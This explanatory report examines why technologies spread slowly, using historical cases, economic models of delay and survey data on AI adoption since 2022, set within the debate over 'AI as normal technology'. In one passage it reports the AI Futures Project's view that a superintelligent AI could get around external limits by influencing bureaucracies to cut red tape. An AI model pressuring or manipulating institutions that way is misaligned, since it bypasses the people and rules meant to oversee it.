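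Sialkot is the clearest evidence that profit doesn't explain every delay. The firms got the die for free and it saved money, but most of them didn't use it. The die was a tiny improvement, though, compared with the tractor, which transformed farming. I conclude only that profit probably explains most of the long delays for major machines, and that conflicts inside firms can add to them.

### Payers and public institutions

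In some sectors the buyer does not receive all the benefits of a technology or does not choose freely whether to use it. American hospitals are a useful example because the government changed their incentives at a known date. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered payments from 2011 to general hospitals that made good use of electronic health records. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals did not qualify.

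In 2017 Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared how fast the share of hospitals with electronic records grew in each group, in percentage points a year.

| | 2008–10 | 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 |

Annual growth rose by 11 points among the eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points among the others. The ineligible hospitals stand in for what would have happened without the payments, so the payments added about 8 points a year. Both groups could buy the same software, so better technology is unlikely to explain the difference.

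However, eligible hospitals were already adopting records systems faster than the others before the payments began, and because they were further along an S-curve, they might have sped up more anyway. The figures also measure how many hospitals had a records system, not how much care improved. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that money can end a delay that might otherwise have continued. A much cheaper system might have had a similar effect, but it would have had less effect if hospitals were reluctant because much of the benefit would go to insurers and patients. The comparison does not test this.

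*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes users' habits, which tend to change slowly but predictably, from coordination problems and rigid institutions, where Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of change is much more uncertain. Their example of an institution that changes slowly is air traffic control, with its mid-twentieth-century equipment. Equipment on the ground and in aircraft has to work together, and nobody can close the system for a year to replace it.

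This is much weaker evidence about causes than the hospital comparison, because no similar group of controllers faced one fewer obstacle. Budgets, safety rules, purchasing procedures and the need for everyone to change together may all contribute, and the long delay is compatible with any mixture of them. The case does show that a technology can remain in use long after better ones exist, even in a sector where mistakes can kill people.

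### Which causes a better technology would remove

A technology that is more capable, more reliable, or cheaper to buy and run would remove a delay that exists because the old method is still better value. These improvements would not directly resolve a pay dispute or an owner's uncertainty about how to lay out a mill, although a large enough gain gives people more reason to solve such problems. The answers in the last column are judgements based on the cases above, and the "partly" entries are the least certain.

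| Cause of delay | Main case | Strength of the evidence for this cause | Would a better or cheaper technology remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old method still costs less | Tractors, hybrid corn | Strong for corn; for tractors, a model that fits | Yes |
| Users already own equipment that works | Steam-powered factories | Fairly strong, from case histories | Partly: it must beat the running cost of the old equipment |
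| Many sites are too small to repay the fixed cost | Small telephone exchanges | Fairly strong, from comparing cities | Yes, if the fixed cost falls or the savings grow |
| Other tasks have to change too | AT&T before 1919 | Moderate, because the machines were also immature | Partly: larger savings justify the changes, but people still have to make them |
| Nobody knows the best way to organise the work | French cotton mills | Fairly strong, but for a late payoff rather than late adoption | Mostly no |
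| Workers lose by the change and owners rely on their advice | Sialkot footballs | Strong, from a small randomised trial | Only if it also stops costing the workers money |
| Buyers have too little financial reason to adopt | American hospitals | Fairly strong, from comparing eligible and ineligible hospitals | Partly: a lower price can replace a subsidy |
| Several organisations must change together | Air traffic control | Weak, from a single case | Mostly no |

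## Economic models of delay and whether AI would remove its causes

Case studies can show what delayed the adoption of a past technology, but not how long a similar obstacle would delay a different one, so economists use models to estimate that. In one model, the delay depends on the number of supporting inventions a technology needs. In another, it depends on the spending on training and procedures that goes with each machine, and in a third, on the share of tasks that still need a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics argue that a capable enough AI would change these quantities by itself, which an electric motor could not do.

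### Complements that somebody has to invent

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, coined the term "general-purpose technologies" and described the incentives that can hold them back. These technologies make research more productive in the industries that use them. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to design a lathe around a motor, and demand for those lathes gives motor makers a reason to improve the motor again.

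However, each side keeps only part of the gain it creates. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $10 million to develop and bring in $7 million, while lathe makers would gain $6 million from it. The total gain is $13 million, so the motor is worth developing, but its maker would lose money on it. Lathe makers have the same problem with designs that would mostly benefit the motor industry. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides only buy from and sell to each other, both will innovate "too little, too late". Each side also struggles to forecast what the other will develop, which slows both further. The machine-tool makers of 1901 fit this description, since they did not generally build machines for direct connection to a motor.

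Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model a whole economy in which a new general-purpose technology is of little use until enough inputs exist that work with it. While people develop those inputs, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only in a second phase, once there are enough inputs, and the next general-purpose technology then restarts the cycle. In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before growth becomes sustained.

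Leaving out most of the model, the length of the first phase is

delay = inputs needed / inputs developed per year

If a technology needs 20 new inputs, the delay is 20 years when researchers develop one a year and five years when they develop four. The long delay therefore comes from an assumption about how quickly people invent things. Helpman and Trajtenberg thought that electrification, and perhaps computers, might fit this pattern, but the pattern does not determine how quickly the inputs are developed, and a faster inventor would shorten the delay.

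### The productivity J-curve

Firm studies in the 1990s suggested that companies had to spend heavily on training and new procedures to get much out of their computers. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this spending affects productivity statistics. While a firm reorganises, its productivity appears to suffer because statisticians count the hours its employees spend on new procedures but do not count the procedures themselves as output. Later, the procedures help the firm produce more, but statisticians do not count them as an input, so productivity appears to grow faster than it really does. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

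For one kind of equipment, and in simpler notation than theirs, the error in the growth of total factor productivity is

true growth − measured growth = *m* × *s* × (*g*₁ − *g*₂)

*m* is the unmeasured investment that goes with each dollar spent on equipment, including output the firm loses during installation. *s* is equipment spending as a share of output, *g*₁ is the growth rate of that spending, and *g*₂ is the growth rate of the equipment stock. In the made-up figures that follow, every dollar of equipment needs three dollars of training and procedures.

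| Stage | *m* | *s* | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | Error in measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1% | 40% | 30% | 0.3 points too low |
| Later | 3 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 0.45 points too high |
| Steady | 3 | 3% | 4% | 4% | none |

In the last row, firms still spend three dollars on training and procedures for every dollar they spend on equipment, but the statistics are accurate because investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

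The J-curve mainly explains why benefits look late. A firm that spends $1 million on useful training has bought something worth about $1 million, so its true productivity has not fallen. The model also includes a real delay, because training comes before its benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also assume that firms lose more and more output the faster they change, which gives firms a reason to spread the change over several years.

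Economists infer the value of these assets from share prices because nobody can observe them directly. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the excess may reflect training, procedures and other things that do not appear on the balance sheet. For American listed companies, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about $2.90 of market value in the simplest comparison, and about $1.85 after controlling for overhead spending and lasting differences between firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later calculated that adjusting for the intangible assets tied to computer hardware and software put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. But share prices also rise when a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic, and the method would count some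 of that increase as intangible assets.

The 2018 version included a rough calculation for AI. American output grew by 2.72% a year in 2000–07 and 2.17% a year in 2010–17. In a 2017 economy of $19.5 trillion, the difference is about $107 billion a year. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so unmeasured investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount to explain the whole slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. In the revised version, they described the effects of AI as small but growing.

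The J-curve is easy to misuse as a forecast, because early productivity figures are weak both for technologies that eventually raise productivity and for those that never do. People who see disappointing statistics and announce that the economy is at the bottom of the J are assuming that the gains will come.

### Weak links

Some tasks limit a process's output no matter how fast the others become. Suppose a report passes through ten people, each of whom needs an hour, and the office handles one report at a time, so each report takes ten hours. If software does five of the steps instantly, a report takes five hours and output doubles. If the five people who did those steps then help the other five, and two people finish a step in half the time, a report takes two and a half hours and output is four times the original level.

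The same result follows if output *Y* is the harmonic mean of the outputs *y* of equally weighted tasks:

1/*Y* = the average of 1/*y* over all tasks

At first every *y* is 1, so *Y* is 1. When a task becomes free, its output is unlimited and its 1/*y* is zero. If half the tasks are free, 1/*Y* = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so *Y* = 2. When workers move from the free tasks to the remaining ones, those tasks have twice as many people and each *y* is 2, so 1/*Y* = ½ × ½ = ¼ and *Y* = 4.

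The harmonic mean is one case of a more general formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use for the American economy. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean has σ = 0.5. If a share β of the tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay where they are

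(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they spread out over the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes the remaining tasks a tighter limit.

| Free share of tasks | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
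| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Weak links mostly postpone the gains from AI, though people sometimes cite them as a reason to expect little from it. In the table, the gains become enormous once nearly all tasks are free. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

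If σ were 1 or more, making a single task free would make output infinite, so much depends on the evidence that σ is lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies in which the average estimate for substitution between capital and labour was 0.3, and recent papers that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ. They also note that the share of business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if very cheap computing cannot replace much of anything else.

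They apply the formula to two thought experiments. Software is about 2% of GDP, so if everything software now does became free, output would rise by about 2% with σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ = 0.3. They take the work a remote worker can do at a computer to be half of labour income and a third of GDP. If AI did all of that work, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3.

The second figure is small partly because it assumes that displaced remote workers don't move into the remaining jobs. If they all did, and worked as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double and, by the same formula, output would rise by about 48%. Retraining half of all workers would take years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

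Jones and Tonetti also model how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. They build on a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automation follows a preset path. In that model, bottlenecks can limit AI's effect on growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In the new model, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks are research. Jones and Tonetti run it with two speeds of machine improvement.

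| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income means the equations no longer describe a real economy, but the years before that point are still informative. Even if every machine improved as fast as computers have, the explosion would take decades.

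The feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion if the following number is greater than 1:

(*l* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

Here *l* is the yearly improvement in people's own work (0.5%), *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the growth rate of output (3%). With σ = 0.3, the historical rate of *x* = 1.7% gives about 0.98, and the computer industry's rate of 4% gives about 2.1. The slow forecast is very close to the boundary, and raising *x* from 1.7% to 2.1% would bring the result to about 1.17.

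The measurement of *x* is also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement" and mark the paper as preliminary. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Past data don't show whether machines will ever take over the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, one in which machines eventually do everything, and one in between. At the historical speed of automation, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Their candidates for the last 3% include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class.

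### The case that AI would do the integration work

In all three models, people build the complements and do the remaining tasks. The critics question this.

| Model | What the delay depends on | How AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented complements | The number of inputs needed and the speed of inventing them | Design the inputs, or work without them |
| Productivity J-curve | The training and procedures each machine needs, and how fast firms can change | Fit into existing procedures, or write the new ones |
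| Weak links | The share of tasks that still need people | Take over those tasks |

The most developed argument that AI would avoid these delays comes from a reply by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They think people can integrate AI into their work almost trivially because it is so general and in some ways so similar to a human. A lawyer consults a chatbot much as they would consult a paralegal, and a politician uses one like a member of staff. Law firms already know how to use paralegals, so if AI can fill that role, they can benefit without inventing much, whereas a cotton spinner's employer in 1790 had to build a factory.

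Others describe AI as labour instead of a tool. *ai is not normal technology* argues that electricity may be the wrong comparison, because every earlier technology complemented human thinking, whereas AI imitates it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that workers with humanlike minds would cause a major debate about whether they were conscious and should have legal rights. That debate would probably slow adoption, so AI may not spread quickly even if it resembles human labour.

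New employees also take effort to absorb. They need access to files, somebody to check their work, and time to learn how the firm works, and a company that took on a thousand at once would have to reorganise. An AI that can do a cutter's job also does not remove the cutter's objection to losing pay, which kept the better die out of most football workshops in Sialkot. If firms can take on AI as they take on workers, they avoid some causes of delay, mainly the need to design special equipment and buildings, but conflicts of interest remain.

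The critics have a stronger case about software. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that better AI methods had not removed the work of building products. Their example was a social media site's recommendation system, which uses very general machine learning but also needs roughly a million lines of other code. *ai is not normal technology* replies that AI agents now write much of that kind of code, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. This reduces one of the causes of delay. Still, somebody has to decide what the product should do, test it and find customers, and so far the amount of code has grown much faster than the number of software releases.

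A harder question is whether AI could learn from experience faster than people and firms have. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will need experiments on people or organisations to gain new scientific and social knowledge, and that societies will not and should not let developers scale up such experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies, as it does about self-driving cars, that future AI may need less data. Some people become very good at social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, and in 2025 ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day.

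French mill owners took decades to find a good layout, and most of the early mills closed. Suppose a similar search takes ten rounds of trial and error, each lasting two years. A learner that needs only three rounds would finish in six years instead of twenty. If the firms allowed it, an AI working in thousands of them could also compare their results, which no mill owner could do. But it would still have to wait to see whether each arrangement worked. Better learning reduces the number of rounds much more easily than the length of each one, except where a simulation can replace the real trial.

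Some critics accept the weak-link model but dispute its dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints on growth. But Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, finds much of Jones's thinking sensible and still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster version, mainly because he expects automation to happen earlier. The model produces rapid growth if given such a date, and it provides no independent reason to reject the date, because how soon AI can do the remaining tasks is an input.

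### Bottlenecks outside the system

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems "cannot be overcome by improving ...". A doctor who relies on a chatbot is still liable for malpractice, and a medical device still needs a regulator's approval. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up most of the steps that were easy to speed up, so the steps AI can improve are often not the ones holding up the work. In law and science, competition can also absorb the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither is better off.

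This is a weak-link argument without the equations. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory research and six years of trials and official review. If AI made the research instant, the drug would arrive in six years instead of ten, or about 1.7 times as fast. Moving the researchers to the trials would not shorten the remaining six years, because patients do not recover or relapse faster when more people watch them. Where the bottleneck is a waiting period, a court date or a legal requirement, the "workers stay" columns of the earlier table apply, and they show much smaller gains.

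The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could get around many such limits, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also expects AI to give intellectual and administrative help with harder cases such as retrofitting factories. Some limits could ease even without superintelligence, since AI can already help with the paperwork that slows some official reviews, and governments can change rules. American hospitals adopted electronic records much faster once the government paid them to, without any sudden improvement in the software.

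Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrow. Improving an AI's design does not directly change a law, but a sufficiently useful AI gives people more reason to change it. How long an external bottleneck lasts then depends on whether people want to keep it. A requirement that somebody take responsibility for a medical decision may last a long time because patients want it. A rule that survives mainly because nobody has bothered to change it will probably not last once keeping it becomes expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI are external "and should be", so part of their reply is a recommendation.

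They also describe how OpenAI has employed engineers who work directly with businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere and the farmers who use its equipment, on such things as personalised advice about pesticides. So in 2025 at least one leading AI company still needed people to fit its AI into a customer's work. This is a single example, and better AI may need less of this help. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, though, the arrangement could also shorten delays, because the supplier learns what its users need instead of dealing with them at arm's length.

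### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project considers all of this secondary. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of its 2025 reply, producing systems so capable that present estimates of AI's limits will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no sudden jump, but point out that exponential growth is also gradual and can still become very steep.

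Laboratories have weak links too. AI research involves choosing questions, writing code, running experiments on a limited number of chips, and judging the results. If AI makes only the coding instant, the other steps determine how long the research takes. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Benjamin Jones (2025) suggesting that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development.

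In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think AI companies are best placed to track this. They also suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

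Some companies have begun to publish such figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. For an upper bound on the speedup, suppose that 26% of equally weighted tasks took no time at all. With σ = 0.5, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast if the researchers stayed at their old tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast if they moved to the remaining ones. The true gain should be smaller, because supervision takes time.

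OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and neither figure is an independent measurement.

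One independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in August, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict judges of other people's answers to their own questions. The result is still compatible with the companies' reports, since the agents did well at engineering and badly at the part of research that isn't clearly specified.

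That leaves judgement as a possible weak link in AI research, along with the supply of chips and the time that experiments take. If judgement remains a weak link, automating the engineering will speed up research moderately. If AI learns to judge research too, the share of free tasks could rise from a quarter to nine tenths. The same formula with σ = 0.5 would then give a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, if researchers could get enough chips to run the extra experiments.

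## Measurements of AI adoption since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, survey researchers, statistical agencies and AI companies have measured how many people and firms use AI and how many hours people spend with it. These measurements provide some of the data for models of delay. They show that more than half of American employees use AI, but that AI use takes up only about 6% of American employees' working hours. Both sides of the argument over the normal-technology view cite the figures that support their case.

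### Users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is the best-known figure on AI adoption. A widely shared chart compares this with the much longer times that Netflix, Spotify and Instagram took. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this chart may be the most misleading one in the debate. Instagram is a social network, which is of little use until one's friends join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue and charged for it. Pokémon Go and Threads grew about as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads then fell short of expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of ChatGPT's users in the first two months were curious people who will try anything with enough buzz. Once they had tried it, growth slowed, and the number of users only doubled in the following year.

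Curiosity explains ChatGPT's later growth less well, since people were still using it every week three years after its release. According to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*, a vendor's compilation of OpenAI's announcements, weekly users rose from 400 million in February 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that the app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, a number that Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight years to reach.

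Epoch AI compared the adoption of ChatGPT with that of household goods, whose trend lines imply that a product launched in 2022 would take about 10.5 years to reach 30% adoption. It estimated that 30% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after about two and a half years. The comparison is loose because the ChatGPT figure counts people and weekly use, while the figures for household goods count households and ownership. Epoch AI also inferred the American share from website visits. But a fourfold gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition. A more important difference is that ChatGPT users already had the phones and computers they needed to use it, whereas families that wanted electric light had to wait for wires to be installed.

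The most useful survey is by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, because it asks the same questions every quarter. Their first comparison, reported by VentureBeat in 2024, found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. The economists attributed the difference to faster uptake at home, probably because AI is cheaper and more portable than early computers were. By 2025 the share was 54.6%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts it at 62% in May 2026.

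Use at work has grown more slowly. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, on the St. Louis Fed's data site, shows 33.3% of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. These two figures give the speed *k* of the S-curve described in the first section:

*k* = [ln(0.452 / 0.548) − ln(0.333 / 0.667)] / 1.75 years ≈ 0.29

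At that speed, use takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% of workers. Epoch AI's trend lines for household goods imply a *k* of about 0.6, at which the same rise would take about seven years. So AI reached its first users far faster than the trend, but has since spread through the rest of the workforce at about half the trend's speed. The calculation assumes every worker will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever have a use for it, the same data give a *k* of about 0.5, which is close to the trend.

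Surveys disagree on whether the use of AI at work is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Hartley and colleagues report a fall, while both the polling company Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming report continued growth towards 50%. Growth has more support, since two surveys found it and user counts point the same way.

### Firms

The US Census Bureau's results on firms' AI use form two separate series because the survey question changed. Until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began to ask about use in any business function. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the first and latest readings of each series.

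| Question | First reading | Latest reading | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (October 2025) | about 61% |
| Use in any business function | 17% (November 2025) | 24% (October 2026) | about 46% |
| Both series joined, which is wrong | 3.7% (September 2023) | 24% (October 2026) | about 83% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the rise in the reported share of firms using AI, from 10% to 17% that autumn, to a new survey question that captured use in marketing, administration, finance and other functions the old question missed. Many firms had therefore adopted AI in these supporting functions before using it to produce their goods or services.

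An unweighted average of firms counts a corner shop as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 37% for firms with at least 250 employees.

In 2025, Epoch AI used data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards, which suggested that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products and that about 80% would do so by 2028. The Census figure at the time was about 9%. Part of the gap comes from the narrow Census question. Ramp's customers are also unusually likely to be early adopters and to be technology or finance firms. Epoch AI tried to correct for the industry mix but could not correct for early adoption.

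Firms have been fairly good at forecasting their own adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of them planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. This gives some weight to a more recent survey of executives in seven countries, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in which only 4% of firms, on net, expect to start using AI over the next three years. If they are right, most of the growth ahead will come from heavier use at firms that already have AI.

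### AI on the clock of earlier technologies

Claims of record speed depend on when the count begins. Esposito and Zhang try to deal with this by giving technologies comparable dates.

| | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | none given |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
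| Internet | none given | Commercial opening, 1995 | none given |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Esposito and Zhang count the years of each technology's adoption from its first usable product. Seven years after GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, 25% used a computer at work, and that share did not reach 46% until 1993, in year 16. The internet reached 42% in year six. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's diffusion at work "has been fast but not without precedent".

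Both of them work at micro1, an AI company, and their paper argues more broadly that statistics overstate the jobs AI destroys, a conclusion that suits the industry. The clock, however, uses public figures, so anyone can recalculate it. The next table recalculates it from each of AI's three dates.

| AI counted from | AI's age in spring 2026, with 45% of workers | Computers at the same stage and about the same age | Internet at the same age, counted from 1995 |
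|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13.5 years | 25%, 13 years after the microprocessor | 42% by year 8 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 25%, 7 years after the first mass-market PCs | 42% |
| 2022 | 3.5 years | 25%, 3 years after the IBM PC | between 16% and 26% |

The computer column shows the same figure three times because every row leads to 1984. Computers and AI happened to take about the same time to get from one stage to the next, so AI is ahead of computers from any of the three dates as long as both technologies start at the same stage. Compared with the internet, however, AI is clearly behind counting from 2012, about level from 2019, and well ahead from 2022.

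Mixing the stages can make AI adoption look either slower or much faster than computer adoption. AI took 13.5 years from 2012 to reach 45% of workers, and computers took 12 years from the IBM PC to reach 46%, so AI looks slightly slower. If the count starts with ChatGPT for AI and the microprocessor for computers, AI took 3.5 years and computers took 22, so AI looks about six times as fast.

Some of Esposito and Zhang's own dates are also open to dispute. They treat GPT-2 as a usable product in 2019, but hardly anyone used it for work then, so their count for AI includes nearly four years in which it had little to offer an office. Their start date for electricity is too late. Edison was selling power in 1882, and motors took about 22 years from then to supply a tenth of factory power, compared with the eight years Esposito and Zhang count.

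### Hours of work

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to all of these counts that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask about this. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all working hours and believed it saved them 2.2%. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how often employees say they use AI. Together with the earlier figures, these surveys give the following picture of the United States in 2026.

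| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 39% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 24% |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% |
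| Working hours that people say it saves | 2.2% |

The share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to about 6.3% less than two years later, a factor of 1.54. Over the same period, the share of people who used it in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, a factor of 1.39. Hours per weekly user therefore rose by a factor of only 1.54 / 1.39 ≈ 1.11, from about 14.5% to 16% of the working week if users work average hours. About three quarters of the growth came from new users. The FRED Blog says that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. This may be true, since new users probably start with a few hours and pull the average down, but the average increase per user is small.

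The factory electrification figures also measure how much of the work used the new technology. Motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, by Esposito and Zhang's count, and AI assists 6.3% of working hours seven years after GPT-2. Hours of AI assistance are not equivalent to horsepower, but they are a closer match than the share of workers who use AI at all. By this measure, AI has no obvious lead over electric motors if the count for electricity starts at Niagara, as Esposito and Zhang's does, but it has a large lead if the count starts in 1882.

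Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and for none of the tasks. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it, although they can all buy the same products. Clerical workers used AI less than would be expected from its capabilities, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. People with more freedom in how they work used it more than expected.

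Comparisons between countries also suggest that adoption depends more on users than on the product. The St. Louis Fed found that 43.0% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026, against 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy. The gap in hours was larger. Americans used AI during 5.2% of their working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany. (The 5.2% differs from the 6.3% because it comes from a separate survey question.) Workers in Germany and the United States have access to much the same chatbots, so the quality of the technology cannot explain much of the gap between them, which probably comes from differences in industries, rules and habits.

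### Use of the strongest models

"Thinking" or reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and do much better on hard questions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. That figure, released by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied to people with free accounts. Narayanan told O'Reilly that fewer than 7% of paying users used such a model daily. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 4% of users were paying in April 2025, so the share for all users was at most about 1.2%.

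In August 2025, Altman wrote that after the release of GPT-5, the share using reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The shares in late 2026 are unclear because OpenAI regularly publishes only a weekly total for ChatGPT as a whole.

Narayanan took the low figure as proof that new habits and skills are the real bottleneck, but the later increase suggests that the cause was product design. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason, so users no longer had to find the right model in a menu, and the share of free users who used reasoning rose about sevenfold within days. Nobody had learned a new skill or changed a procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the automatic switch in their guide, and this explanation fits their distinction between a method and a usable product. But it makes the 1% an example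 of slow innovation, which one company fixed with a better design, rather than slow diffusion.

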